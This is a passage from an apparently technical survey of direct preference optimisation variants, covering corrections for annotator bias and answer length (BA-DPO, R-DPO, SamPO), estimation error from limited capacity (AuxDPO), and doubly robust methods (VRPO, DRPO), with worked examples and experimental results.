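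On Pythia-410M, a small model, DPO raised the average margin by 14.5 but lowered the log-probability of the preferred answers by 11.9. Gate-DPO raised the margin by only 8.5 to 8.9, but made the preferred answers slightly more likely. HyPO's experiments track margins and rankings, which wouldn't show whether preferred answers had become less likely. The two corrections could be combined, since clipping acts on pairs whose rejected answer is relatively likely under the reference model, and the gate acts on answers that have become unlikely.

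*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts β during training without changing the reference model or the form of the loss. After each batch, it lowers β if β times the average relative margin is above a target, and raises β if the product is below it. This keeps the typical gradient weight from shrinking as margins grow. With Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.7 per cent, compared with 19.2 for DPO and at most 20.3 for predetermined β schedules.

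When LSC-DPO lowers β, it also reduces β|Δref|, so the optimal policy needs a smaller majority to reverse the reference model's ranking. This helps pessimistic pairs without identifying them. But it changes β for every pair, including those the reference model ranked correctly, and the final strength of the KL penalty depends on how training went rather than on a choice made in advance.

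## Tilting the reference against a named attribute

Clipping changes how DPO handles disagreements between the labels and the reference model. If annotators share a preference for length, Markdown formatting or a certain kind of name, clipping can't remove it, because the labels reflect it. To correct for it, a developer has to name the attribute and decide how much of the annotators' preference for it counts as bias, which the votes alone can't determine. Once that amount is fixed, the correction is ordinary DPO with a reference tilted against the attribute.

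### How a shared preference enters the policy

Let a(x, y) be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Annotators with a bias b towards the attribute vote as if the answer's reward were r(x, y) + b a(x, y). DPO fits this perceived reward, so its optimal policy is proportional to

πref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) + b a(x, y))/β).

Suppose two answers are equally good, but annotators choose the one with the attribute 55 per cent of the time. That is a bias of 0.2 in log-odds. At β = 0.1, it shifts the policy's log-odds by 2, which turns an even split into 88 to 12.

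Length is the best-documented case. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that preferred answers in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues averaged 79.6 tokens, compared with 75.7 for rejected ones. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. DPO models trained on these data wrote answers about twice as long, and a smaller β made them longer still.

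Preference data can consistently favour an attribute even without annotators. Some developers build preference pairs by always taking the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows that any attribute one model produces more often than the other then predicts the label across the whole dataset. If the stronger model uses Markdown in 80 per cent of its answers and the weaker one in 30 per cent, independently, the answer with Markdown is preferred in 90 per cent of the pairs where only one answer has it, and DPO treats that preference as reward.

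### Bias-Adjusted DPO

Ferrara and colleagues put the bias into the model of the votes and keep it out of the reward. In Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), annotator k has a bias parameter bₖ and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) + bₖ a(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − bₖ a(x, y₂)).

Replacing r with the implicit reward cancels Z(x) as usual. Let d = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻), so that d is 1 if only the preferred answer has the attribute, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 if the two match. The loss on a vote by annotator k is

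−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) + bₖd),

and the gradient weight becomes

σ(−β(Δθ − Δref) − bₖd).

With bₖ = 1 and a policy that still equals the reference model, the weight is 0.269 when only the preferred answer has the attribute, 0.731 when only the rejected one has it, and 0.5 when they match. Votes that follow the bias therefore change the policy less than votes against it. On a pair that differs only in the attribute, this annotator chooses the answer with the attribute 73.1 per cent of the time. Those votes have weight 0.269 and the other 26.9 per cent have weight 0.731, so their effects cancel and the policy stays where it is on average. Under DPO, it would move until its log-odds had shifted by 10.

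Training estimates the bias parameters together with the policy. A parameter rises when the attribute wins more of that annotator's votes than the model predicts, and falls when it wins fewer. There are three ways to set the parameters up:

- **Pooled.** All annotators share one parameter per attribute, so the method needs no annotator identities.
- **Free.** Each annotator has a separate parameter.
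- **Shared mean.** Each annotator's bias is a common mean plus an individual deviation, bₖ = b̄ + eₖ.

The free and shared-mean versions can express the same biases but learn at different speeds. Every vote on a pair that differs in the attribute updates a shared mean, while a free parameter is updated only by its own annotator's votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent the average of m free parameters moves m times more slowly. They estimate a much smaller factor, about 3.5 for 227 annotators, under the Adam optimiser they used.

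The delay still mattered. With length declared as the attribute on MultiPref, the free version removed 17 per cent of the lengthening that DPO caused, while the other two versions each removed about half. Assigning votes to random annotators gave almost the same result, 16 per cent, so the free version gained nothing from the annotators' identities.

### The equivalent tilted reference

For a fixed b, the pooled loss contains an offset that is a difference of scores, with f = −b a(x, y). By the equivalence for such offsets, it is DPO with the reference

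π̃ref(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x) exp(−b a(x, y)/β).

With b = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the tilt divides the attribute's odds by e⁸, or about 3,000. Biased votes multiply the odds by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the optimal policy is πref exp(r/β).

The policy still starts from the original model rather than the tilted one, so on a pair where only the preferred answer has the attribute, the policy's margin starts 8 above the tilted reference's margin and the pair's gradient weight starts at 0.31. If annotators have different biases, each one's votes are in effect compared with a different tilted reference, so no single reference reproduces the loss. The equivalence also fails for length on MultiPref, where an answer counts as long only relative to the other answer in its pair.

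Training can safely estimate b because the offset changes sign when the answers swap places, unless the answer with more of the attribute wins every vote in which the two differ on it. In that case, b grows without limit for a fixed policy. This could easily happen with data from two generators if the stronger model always uses Markdown and the weaker one never does.

### R-DPO: a fixed coefficient for length

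Park and colleagues had already derived a special case, usually called R-DPO. They subtract α times the answer's length in tokens, |y|, from the reward in the RLHF objective. The same substitution as before gives the loss

−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)).

The length term has a plus sign, which is easy to get wrong because people expect a penalty to be subtracted. A minus sign would reward length. When the preferred answer is longer, the positive term reduces the loss and the gradient weight, so the policy learns less from the pair.

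R-DPO is therefore pooled BA-DPO with the token count as the attribute and a coefficient α that the developer sets by hand. BA-DPO also allows continuous attributes, so it could learn α instead.

A small α can have a large effect because the tilt multiplies an answer's probability by e^(−α/β) for every token. Suppose a reference model stops with probability 0.005 after each token, so its answers average 200 tokens. At β = 0.1, the tilted reference averages 19 tokens with α = 0.005 and 5 tokens with α = 0.02. The annotators' preference for longer answers has to offset this shortening. If that preference is weaker than α, the policy's answers end up shorter than the original model's.

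Park and colleagues used α between 0.005 and 0.05. (One passage gives 0.2 and 0.5 for the summaries, but the figures in the appendix have 0.02 and 0.05.) They trained Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, the penalty shortened answers considerably without a statistically significant change in win rate. The benefit was clearer at equal length. Penalised runs with a small β produced answers as long as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20 per cent higher on dialogue and 15 per cent higher on summaries. The penalty let the policy move further from the reference model without making its answers longer.

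### SamPO: a change to the sum over tokens

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the labels are only part of the problem. An answer's log-ratio of policy to reference probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has, and sums only their log-ratios. For answers of 200 and 100 tokens, this halves the longer answer's log-ratio on average.

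SamPO doesn't correspond to a tilted reference, because it shrinks the policy's term along with the reference's. It also counts all of a 200-token answer when the other answer in the pair is longer, but only half of it when the other answer has 100 tokens, so the same answer has a different implicit reward in each pair.

More importantly, SamPO does not model the annotators' preference for longer answers. If the labels favour long answers, the policy still learns to favour them, perhaps more strongly than under DPO. Suppose a 200-token answer is preferred to a 100-token one, and training changes only the longer answer's probability. Ignoring sampling noise, its log-ratio must rise by 2Δr/β to reach the optimum, twice as much as under DPO.

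To show that the sum matters, Lu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on two subsets of UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. With DPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 for the first subset and 40.6 for the second. SamPO raised the second score to 49.7. But length predicts the label perfectly in both subsets, so DPO's low score may come from the model learning to give extremely short answers as well as from the unequal number of terms.

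SamPO's effect on length also varied between datasets. Its answers averaged 339 tokens after training on UltraFeedback, compared with 372 for DPO, and 113 compared with 250 on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. On the Reddit summaries they were longer, at 70 tokens compared with 54. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) too addresses only length. Its method rewrites the likelihood to separate verbosity from the rest of the answer's information, and shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent.

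### What the votes can determine

The length methods avoid estimating the bias. BA-DPO estimates it, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes determine only how annotators' biases differ, not the bias they share.

Suppose two sets of rewards and biases predict the same votes, and only answer A in a pair has the attribute. If the reward of A relative to B is higher by c in the second set, the bias of every annotator who judged the pair must be lower by c, or the predicted votes would change. The biases of any two annotators who judged the same such pair must therefore shift by the same amount. If chains of these shared pairs connect all the annotators, all their biases shift by the same amount and the differences between them stay fixed.

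The votes do not determine the shared level, because adding c to the reward of every answer with the attribute and subtracting c from every bias leaves all the vote probabilities unchanged. Suppose two annotators judge many pairs that differ only in the attribute. The first chooses the answer with the attribute 73.1 per cent of the time, and the second chooses it 50 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, each row below fits their votes perfectly.

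| Reward for the attribute | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias | Change in the policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | × 148 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | × 22,026 |

In the top row, the attribute is worthless and the first annotator is biased towards it. In the bottom row, it is valuable and the second annotator is biased against it. The last column gives the factor e^(c/β) for a reward of c. If a model starts with the attribute in half of its responses, that share stays the same in the top row and rises to 99.995 per cent in the bottom row.

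In practice, the optimiser determines the level. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model and all biases at zero. In the main experiments, the bias parameters had a learning rate of 0.01. The policy's learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of updating all the weights. The bias parameters therefore absorbed most of the shared preference before the policy could.

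In a calibration run with LoRA on a small model, pooled BA-DPO removed 93 and 84 per cent of DPO's shift on two attributes. When the policy's learning rate was four times higher, it removed only 72 and 55 per cent, although the learned bias was nearly the same. Fixing b in advance would avoid this dependence on the settings at the optimum, but someone would then have to choose b.

### Keeping the reference's rate or choosing a target

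Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to choose the shared level, which they call anchors. Anchoring to the reference means that the policy should show the attribute as often as the reference model does. Their main experiments aim for this by starting all the biases at zero. Anchoring to a target means choosing a rate t and shifting the policy's reward for the attribute by

c = β(logit t − logit p), where logit p = log(p/(1 − p))

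and p is the current rate. An 8-billion-parameter reference model in their experiments signed answers with a woman's name with probability 0.465. At β = 0.1, a shift of 0.014 would bring it to one half. For a DPO policy trained on biased votes, which had reached 0.967, the shift is −0.34.

The researchers tested target anchoring on smaller policies that DPO had pushed to a probability of 0.96 for women's names and 0.99 for names associated with Black Americans. Each policy answered 3,000 new prompts, and they changed the signatures to create pairs that differed in only one attribute. They used every pair in both orders, so the data contained no net preference and only a fixed offset moved the policy. The calculated offset lowered the probabilities only to 0.74 and 0.75. After calibration on one seed, the averages over three seeds were 0.50 and 0.47, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.07 and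 0.08. The procedure needed no annotators and didn't noticeably change answer length or the judge's scores.

Both anchors fit the votes equally well, so choosing between them is a value judgement. Anchoring to the reference treats whatever pre-training produced as neutral. An even split seems a natural target for names, but a developer could also want to match some population or leave the choice to the user. Length has no obvious fair value, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Even declaring an attribute is a judgement, because the developer is deciding that annotators' shared taste for Markdown, for example, is no reason to use it.

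Trusted labels can also set the level, though deciding whose labels to trust is a value judgement. If some annotators are known to be unbiased, their parameters are zero and the other annotators' parameters follow from the differences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea when an AI model supplies most of the labels. It uses a smaller human-labelled dataset to estimate and correct the error that AI labels introduce into the DPO loss.

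### The planted-bias experiment

In their experiment with signed answers, Ferrara and colleagues planted the bias so that they knew how much there was to remove. They used 7,177 answer pairs from UltraFeedback and a pool of 89 first names, each coded as a woman's or man's name and as white or Black. Some pairs had matching signatures or none, some had the same answer under two names, and some had different answers under different names.

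The sixty simulated annotators belonged to three groups, and four annotators then voted on each pair. Their votes followed the BA-DPO model, with quality based on GPT-4's scores. The average planted bias was about 1 for each attribute. All three groups leaned towards women's names, but one group leaned slightly against Black-coded names. The researchers fine-tuned the reference model on randomly signed answers, so it started almost balanced.

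They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B in full and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, for 1,000 steps at β = 0.1 with three seeds. The rates below are the probabilities the model assigned to names at the signature position, averaged over 300 prompts.

| Method | Woman's name, 0.5B | Black-coded name, 0.5B | Woman's name, 8B | Black-coded name, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.521 |
| DPO | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.986 |
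| BA-DPO, pooled | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.492 | 0.555 |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.491 | 0.552 |

BA-DPO removed 81 to 95 per cent of DPO's shift. Its KL divergence from the reference was about two thirds of DPO's, and there was no loss in the judge's scores once the signatures were removed. Results with Mistral-7B were similar. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to groups of annotators with a high loss, removed only 4 to 18 per cent of the shift, because a bias that most annotators share causes little disagreement between groups.

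The two BA-DPO versions produced nearly identical policies. The individual deviations were still useful for describing the annotators, because they predicted held-out votes as well as the true planted biases did. When the annotators are real, these deviations are estimates of individual people's prejudices, and the researchers recommend treating them as personal data.

These results call for caution because the simulated votes follow exactly the model that BA-DPO assumes, which makes this close to its best case, and because the runs were short. On pairs that differ only in whether the name is a woman's, the votes have log-odds of 0.95, which at β = 0.1 would eventually shift a DPO policy by 9.5, but DPO had moved only 3.3. In the one 0.5B run with a reported value, BA-DPO's bias parameter for women's names ended at 0.68. If it stayed there, the optimal policy would still be shifted by (0.95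 − 0.68)/0.1 = 2.7, enough to turn an even split into 94 per cent. That is not a forecast, since the parameter might well keep rising with more training, but the removal figures describe the policy after 1,000 steps and not at the optimum.

Users see sampled names, not probabilities. Many Black-coded names in the pool begin with the same few tokens, and the sampling settings favoured those tokens. The balanced 0.5B reference model therefore used a Black-coded name in 79 per cent of its signed answers, and pooled BA-DPO did so in 91 per cent.

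### Real annotators and the held-out gap

MultiPref provides a test with 227 real annotators. In 58.7 per cent of the judgments, one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and the longer one won 73 per cent of those. Since nobody knows the right length, Ferrara and colleagues also measured the held-out gap. They measured accuracy as how often the sign of the relative margin matched the annotators' votes on held-out pairs, then subtracted the accuracy on pairs with the same attribute value from the accuracy on pairs with different values. A policy that has absorbed the bias predicts votes better when the attribute differs, so its gap is positive.

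| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 335 | 0.001 | 347 | 0.046 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of DPO's lengthening in both models. With SamPO, the small model's answers were clearly longer than with DPO, while the difference for the large model was within the noise. R-DPO removed 77 to 89 per cent of the lengthening, but its negative gap suggests that it overcorrected. R-DPO's correction grows with the difference in length between the two answers, whereas BA-DPO applies the same correction to every pair that passes the threshold. For the small model, BA-DPO learned a bias of about 0.8, which matches R-DPO's correction for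 a difference of 160 tokens. For a difference of 400 tokens, R-DPO's correction is 2.0.

But the right gap isn't quite zero. Suppose one answer in every pair is better by 1 in reward, the annotators have a bias of 1 towards the attribute, and the better answer has the attribute half the time. A policy that always ranks the better answer higher matches 73.1 per cent of votes when the attribute is the same, but only 69.0 per cent when it differs, because the biased votes are harder to predict. Its gap is −0.04, the same as R-DPO's. If longer answers are actually better, the right gap may be positive.

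The separate accuracies are more informative. In a single-seed run with the small model, R-DPO matched only 46.9 per cent of votes on pairs that differed in length, which is worse than guessing and so does point to a reversed preference. The separate accuracies also make BA-DPO's result less impressive. Apart from one collapsed run, all the small policies matched only about 52 per cent of votes on pairs of similar length, so BA-DPO closed the gap by predicting almost equally badly on both kinds of pair. The judge's scores can't settle the question of quality here either, because at 8B they rose with answer length.

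### Undeclared attributes and displaced pressure

BA-DPO corrects only the attributes the developer declares. In a single-seed version of the planted experiment, Ferrara and colleagues declared women's names but not Black-coded ones. The probability of Black-coded names stayed at 0.986, as under DPO. More surprisingly, BA-DPO removed only 28 per cent of DPO's shift towards women's names, compared with 89 per cent when both attributes were declared. The policy concentrated on Black women's names, so the undeclared preference for Black-coded names also raised the probability of women's names.

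A length penalty may also push a policy towards formatting. At α = 0.02, R-DPO cut the small model's answers on MultiPref to 138 tokens and raised the length-adjusted share with Markdown to 0.70, compared with 0.62 for DPO. But this was a single run, and the policy had broken down, with a judge scoring it below the untrained reference. At α = 0.005, R-DPO's Markdown rate was indistinguishable from DPO's. When the researchers declared formatting in BA-DPO instead, the small model's held-out gap for formatting fell from 0.066 to almost zero, but DPO itself had barely changed the Markdown rate.

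The evidence for displaced pressure is stronger in reinforcement learning. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model with and without a length penalty, using four seeds per setting. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens. It also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and reduced its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

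The held-out gap could miss this kind of failure because it uses only answers from the dataset. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between length and implicit reward on dataset answers, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in implicit reward on the policy's own answers. A developer who corrects for length therefore also needs to measure confidence, formatting and factual accuracy in what the trained model writes.

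## Correcting estimation error from limited capacity or a misspecified reference

Even with faultless annotators and unlimited labels, estimation error can arise because a network with limited capacity may be unable to reach the optimal margin on every pair. This problem is separate from unwanted annotator preferences, which a tilted reference can cancel. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that estimation error can leave the trained policy worse than the model it started from.

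### DPO as a projection

Each setting of a network's parameters gives every possible answer an implicit reward. A network with d parameters can therefore express only a d-dimensional surface of reward functions, inside a space with one dimension per answer. If the true reward lies on that surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise the model is misspecified, in statisticians' terms, and DPO finds the point on the surface that minimises

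Σ n(A, B) KL(p(A, B) ‖ pθ(A, B)),

where n(A, B) is the number of comparisons between A and B, p is the true probability that A wins, and pθ is the probability that the policy implies. This holds because the expected DPO loss on a pair equals the KL divergence between the two probabilities plus an entropy term that the policy can't change.

### Three answers and one parameter

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't make A more likely relative to C without making B less likely. B is the best answer, so θ should be negative.

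Let t = βθ. The implicit reward margin is t for A over C, −t for B over C and 2t for A over B. The true differences are 1, 2 and −1, which would require t to be 1, −2 and −0.5 respectively, so no single value of t fits all three pairs.

Now suppose the data contain 50 comparisons of A with C but only five of each other pair. The expected loss is smallest where

50(σ(t) − 0.731) + 5(σ(t) − 0.119) + 10(σ(2t) − 0.269) = 0,

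which gives t = 0.40. At β = 1 the policies are as follows.

| Policy | θ | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, counts 50, 5 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |

With unbalanced counts, DPO favours the second-best answer and makes the best one the least likely of the three. IPO makes the same mistake but moves θ less, to 0.10.

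The formal result requires a large β, but this example works at any β, because the implicit margins are exactly proportional to βθ and any positive θ lowers the expected reward. A smaller β makes the reversal more extreme. At β = 0.1, θ is 4, and the policy assigns a probability of 98 per cent to A and 0.03 per cent to B.

RLHF with the correct reward can't reduce the expected reward in this way, since the policy could always stay at the reference model, where the penalty is zero. This comparison somewhat favours RLHF, because a learned reward model is also a network and can be misspecified, although it isn't limited to rewards that the policy can express.

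The reversal needs quite lopsided data. If annotators compare A with B and B with C equally often, they must compare A with C more than 3.65 times as often as either other pair before θ turns positive. If both answers were sampled from the uniform reference model, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would move θ in the right direction. If another model generated the answers, with A and C equally common, DPO would reverse the preference once B made up less than about 12 per cent of them. The reversal therefore depends on both limited capacity and the source of the answers.

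### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives each answer an offset δ that absorbs the part of the reward the policy can't express. The loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) + δ(x, y⁺) − δ(x, y⁻)).

Training adjusts the policy and the offsets together, but only certain offsets are allowed. To find them, consider what RLHF does when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. Let θ₀ be the reference model's parameters, and let g(x, y) be the gradient of its log-probability for an answer. For a small move from θ₀ to θ, the expected reward changes by about (θ − θ₀)ᵀE[r g], and the KL divergence is about ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀), where F = E[g gᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix. Both averages are over answers from the reference model. The best policy therefore satisfies

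βF(θ∗ − θ₀) = E[r g].

The reward enters this equation only through E[r g]. Adding δ to the reward leaves the solution unchanged if E[δ g] = 0. In matrix form, this condition is Aδ = 0, so the allowed offsets are the null space of A. Each column of A corresponds to one answer and contains that answer's gradient multiplied by the probability of its prompt and by the reference model's probability of the answer.

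In the example, g is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the condition is simply that A and B have equal offsets. After subtracting 1 from every reward, which changes no preference, the rewards split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = −0.5 × (1, −1, 0) + 1.5 × (1, 1, 0).

The policy learns the first part and the offsets absorb the second. All three pairs now fit exactly, so the comparison counts no longer affect the result. At β = 1, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 2.20 with either set of counts.

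For fixed δ, the correction is a difference of scores, so it is equivalent to DPO with a tilted reference proportional to πref exp(−δ/β). In the example, that reference gives C a probability of 0.69 and the other two 0.15 each. A tilt against a named attribute applies the same coefficient to every answer with that attribute, whereas AuxDPO learns a separate tilt for each answer.

The null-space condition is essential because, without it, the labels would no longer determine the policy. If the offsets δ were free, the policy could stay at the reference model while δ reproduced the whole reward and fitted every label probability perfectly. Any other policy could achieve the same loss with a different δ. With one label per pair, the offsets could also memorise the labels. Raising the offset of every preferred answer would reduce the loss and shrink the gradient weight on the policy towards zero.

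The local formula also explains why ordinary DPO did almost as well with equal counts. When reward differences are small, DPO's projection is approximately a least-squares fit. If both answers in each pair come independently from the reference model, that fit has the same solution as the formula for θ∗. In the example, the fit gives exactly −0.5, and DPO's −0.43 differs only because rewards of 1, 2 and 3 aren't close enough together. Collecting comparisons between the reference model's own answers is therefore an alternative to AuxDPO, at least where AuxDPO's theory applies.

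### From the null space to a large model

The theory assumes far more possible answers than parameters, but a training set contains far fewer answers than the model has parameters. AuxDPO stores two offsets per pair, so 61,000 pairs have 122,000 offsets. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model imposes 8 billion equations on them. Unless the answers' gradients are linearly dependent, the only exact solution is to set every offset to zero (δ = 0), which reduces AuxDPO to plain DPO.

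Gopalan and colleagues use the exact null space only when few parameters are trainable. For large models, they instead penalise the size of Aδ within each batch. This penalty alone would push the offsets towards zero, so they also add a small bonus for larger offsets and cap each one at 1. These offsets violate the condition to some degree, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

The batch penalty also estimates E[δ g] from the answers in the dataset, which is correct only if the reference model generated them. Other models generated the answers in UltraFeedback, the training set for half of the experiments. Computing the reference gradients also takes more memory. Most GPUs in the 8-billion-parameter runs used about 82 GiB, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

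The measured gains are still large. Llama-3.1-8B was tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, after training on either UltraFeedback or preference pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions. In the table, DPOP is DPO with an added penalty for making the preferred answer less likely.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
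| Before preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

A second set of tests measured how often three models assigned a higher probability to the better of two answers. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. IPO beat AuxDPO once, and no other method did. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, training Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its accuracy by 8 per cent relative to the untrained model, while training with AuxDPO raised it by 18 per cent.

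It is less clear that the theory explains why AuxDPO outperforms DPO. In runs with 20 random seeds, AuxDPO was well ahead when only the last block of layers or a small LoRA adapter was trainable, as one would expect if limited capacity were the problem. But it was also 12 points ahead on MMLU-Pro after full fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, where capacity should matter least. The offsets may instead have accounted for part of each label and kept the policy from fitting individual pairs too closely. A run with offsets but no null-space penalty would help separate the two explanations, but the ablations vary the number of trainable parameters instead.

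### How far the large-β assumption reaches

The proof that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF solution holds only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model. In the three-answer example, we can compute the exact RLHF optimum and compare AuxDPO's solution with it, including at the usual β of 0.1.

| β | θ under DPO (unbalanced counts) | θ under AuxDPO | Exact RLHF optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
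| 10 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.053 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | −5.0 | −20 |

AuxDPO has the right sign in every row, but it moves only half as far as it should at β = 1 and a quarter as far at β = 0.1. This does little practical harm here because θ = −5 already gives the best answer 99 per cent of the probability.

A larger model could do worse, because the true objective may have several peaks, while a quadratic approximation has only one. At β = 0.1, the exact objective in this example has a second, lower peak near θ = 10, where the policy almost always gives the second-best answer. An RLHF run that started from DPO's solution at θ = 4 would climb to that lower peak.

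### When another model wrote the answers

In statistical papers on preference training, πref is often both the anchor for the KL penalty and the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. These papers call the reference misspecified when the model in the loss did not write the answers. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an unrestricted policy with enough comparisons reaches the same DPO optimum regardless of which model wrote the answers. The mismatch therefore matters mainly when the policy is restricted, the preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, or data are scarce.

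Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the reference model to generate extra comparisons. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains an auxiliary preference model that predicts which of two answers an annotator would choose. This model can be more flexible than Bradley-Terry and can represent cyclic preferences. The loss for each labelled pair is then

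ℓ(labelled pair) − ℓ̄(same pair) + ℓ̄(fresh pair).

Here ℓ is an ordinary preference loss such as DPO's. The loss ℓ̄ replaces the human label with the auxiliary model's probabilities and uses them to average ℓ over both possible labels. The fresh pair is two new answers to the same prompt, sampled from the reference model.

If the reference model generated the data, the second and third terms cancel on average, even if the auxiliary model is poor. If instead the auxiliary model is accurate, the first and second terms cancel on average, which leaves a loss on fresh pairs with correct label probabilities. VRPO is therefore doubly robust, meaning that only one of the two models has to be correct.

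Ye and colleagues prove consistency under this either-or condition only when the reward and preference models being trained can match the truth. In that setting, the first term is consistent on its own, whichever model generated the pairs. The theorem therefore shows that the two added terms preserve consistency if one component is correct, but it doesn't show that they repair DPO. Ye and colleagues describe double robustness as a by-product.

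VRPO's main claimed benefit is lower variance when the trained model is misspecified. In that case, the expected gradient at the best-fitting policy is zero only on average over pairs, so the particular pairs in the dataset add noise. VRPO removes much of that noise by comparing each pair with fresh pairs. If the reference model generated the data, this doesn't change the best-fitting policy, so VRPO and DPO would reach the same policy with unlimited labels.

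This changes when the answer pairs come from a source other than the reference. In the three-answer example with unbalanced counts, an accurate auxiliary model would let VRPO replace the unbalanced pairs with new ones drawn from the uniform reference. The optimum would move from θ = 0.40 to −0.43, and the reversal would disappear. The cancellation still applies in this case, although the theorem doesn't cover it, but it requires the auxiliary model to be accurate on comparisons that are rare in its training data.

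### What the VRPO experiments found

To test double robustness, Ye and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the true reward on a scale up to 1. The expected reward was around 0.95 at most sampling temperatures when both components were correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was correct, and below 0.8 when neither was. The wrong preference model was a severe test because it reversed every true probability, but the correct one was the true preference function, which no developer has. A more realistic version of the method, with an auxiliary model built from DPO's reward estimates, still beat DPO.

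In the VRPO experiments on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), the reference model was fine-tuned on both answers in each pair. This is a sensible way to imitate the unknown model that wrote the answers, because it wrote the rejected ones too. GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's 78 to 81 per cent of the time. VRPO used a hinge loss instead of the logistic one, but this doesn't explain the gain, because DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO.

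The judge probably explains some of VRPO's advantage. In one published sample, it praised the "rich explanatory context" of VRPO's answer, which was the longest and falsely stated that "meta" is the Greek word for metamorphosis. The length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 are more modest. Against the fine-tuned starting model, VRPO won 93.0 per cent of comparisons, DPO 83.9 per cent, and Dr. DPO, a variant designed for mislabelled pairs, 92.2 per cent. VRPO's lead over DPO is solid, but its lead over Dr. DPO is within the noise.

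To test VRPO with a misspecified reference, the researchers used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. Their reference was a public model trained on a filtered version of the data. VRPO still won more than half of its comparisons with DPO, but its advantage was smaller than on HH. The researchers attribute this to the reference, which is plausible, but the task and the data also changed. Training on one dataset with both a good and a bad reference would better isolate the reference's effect.

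### A doubly robust objective

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the VRPO group, applies the idea to the objective itself. Its method, DRPO, maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one from the model that generated the data, minus a KL penalty. Like IPO, DRPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model to hold.

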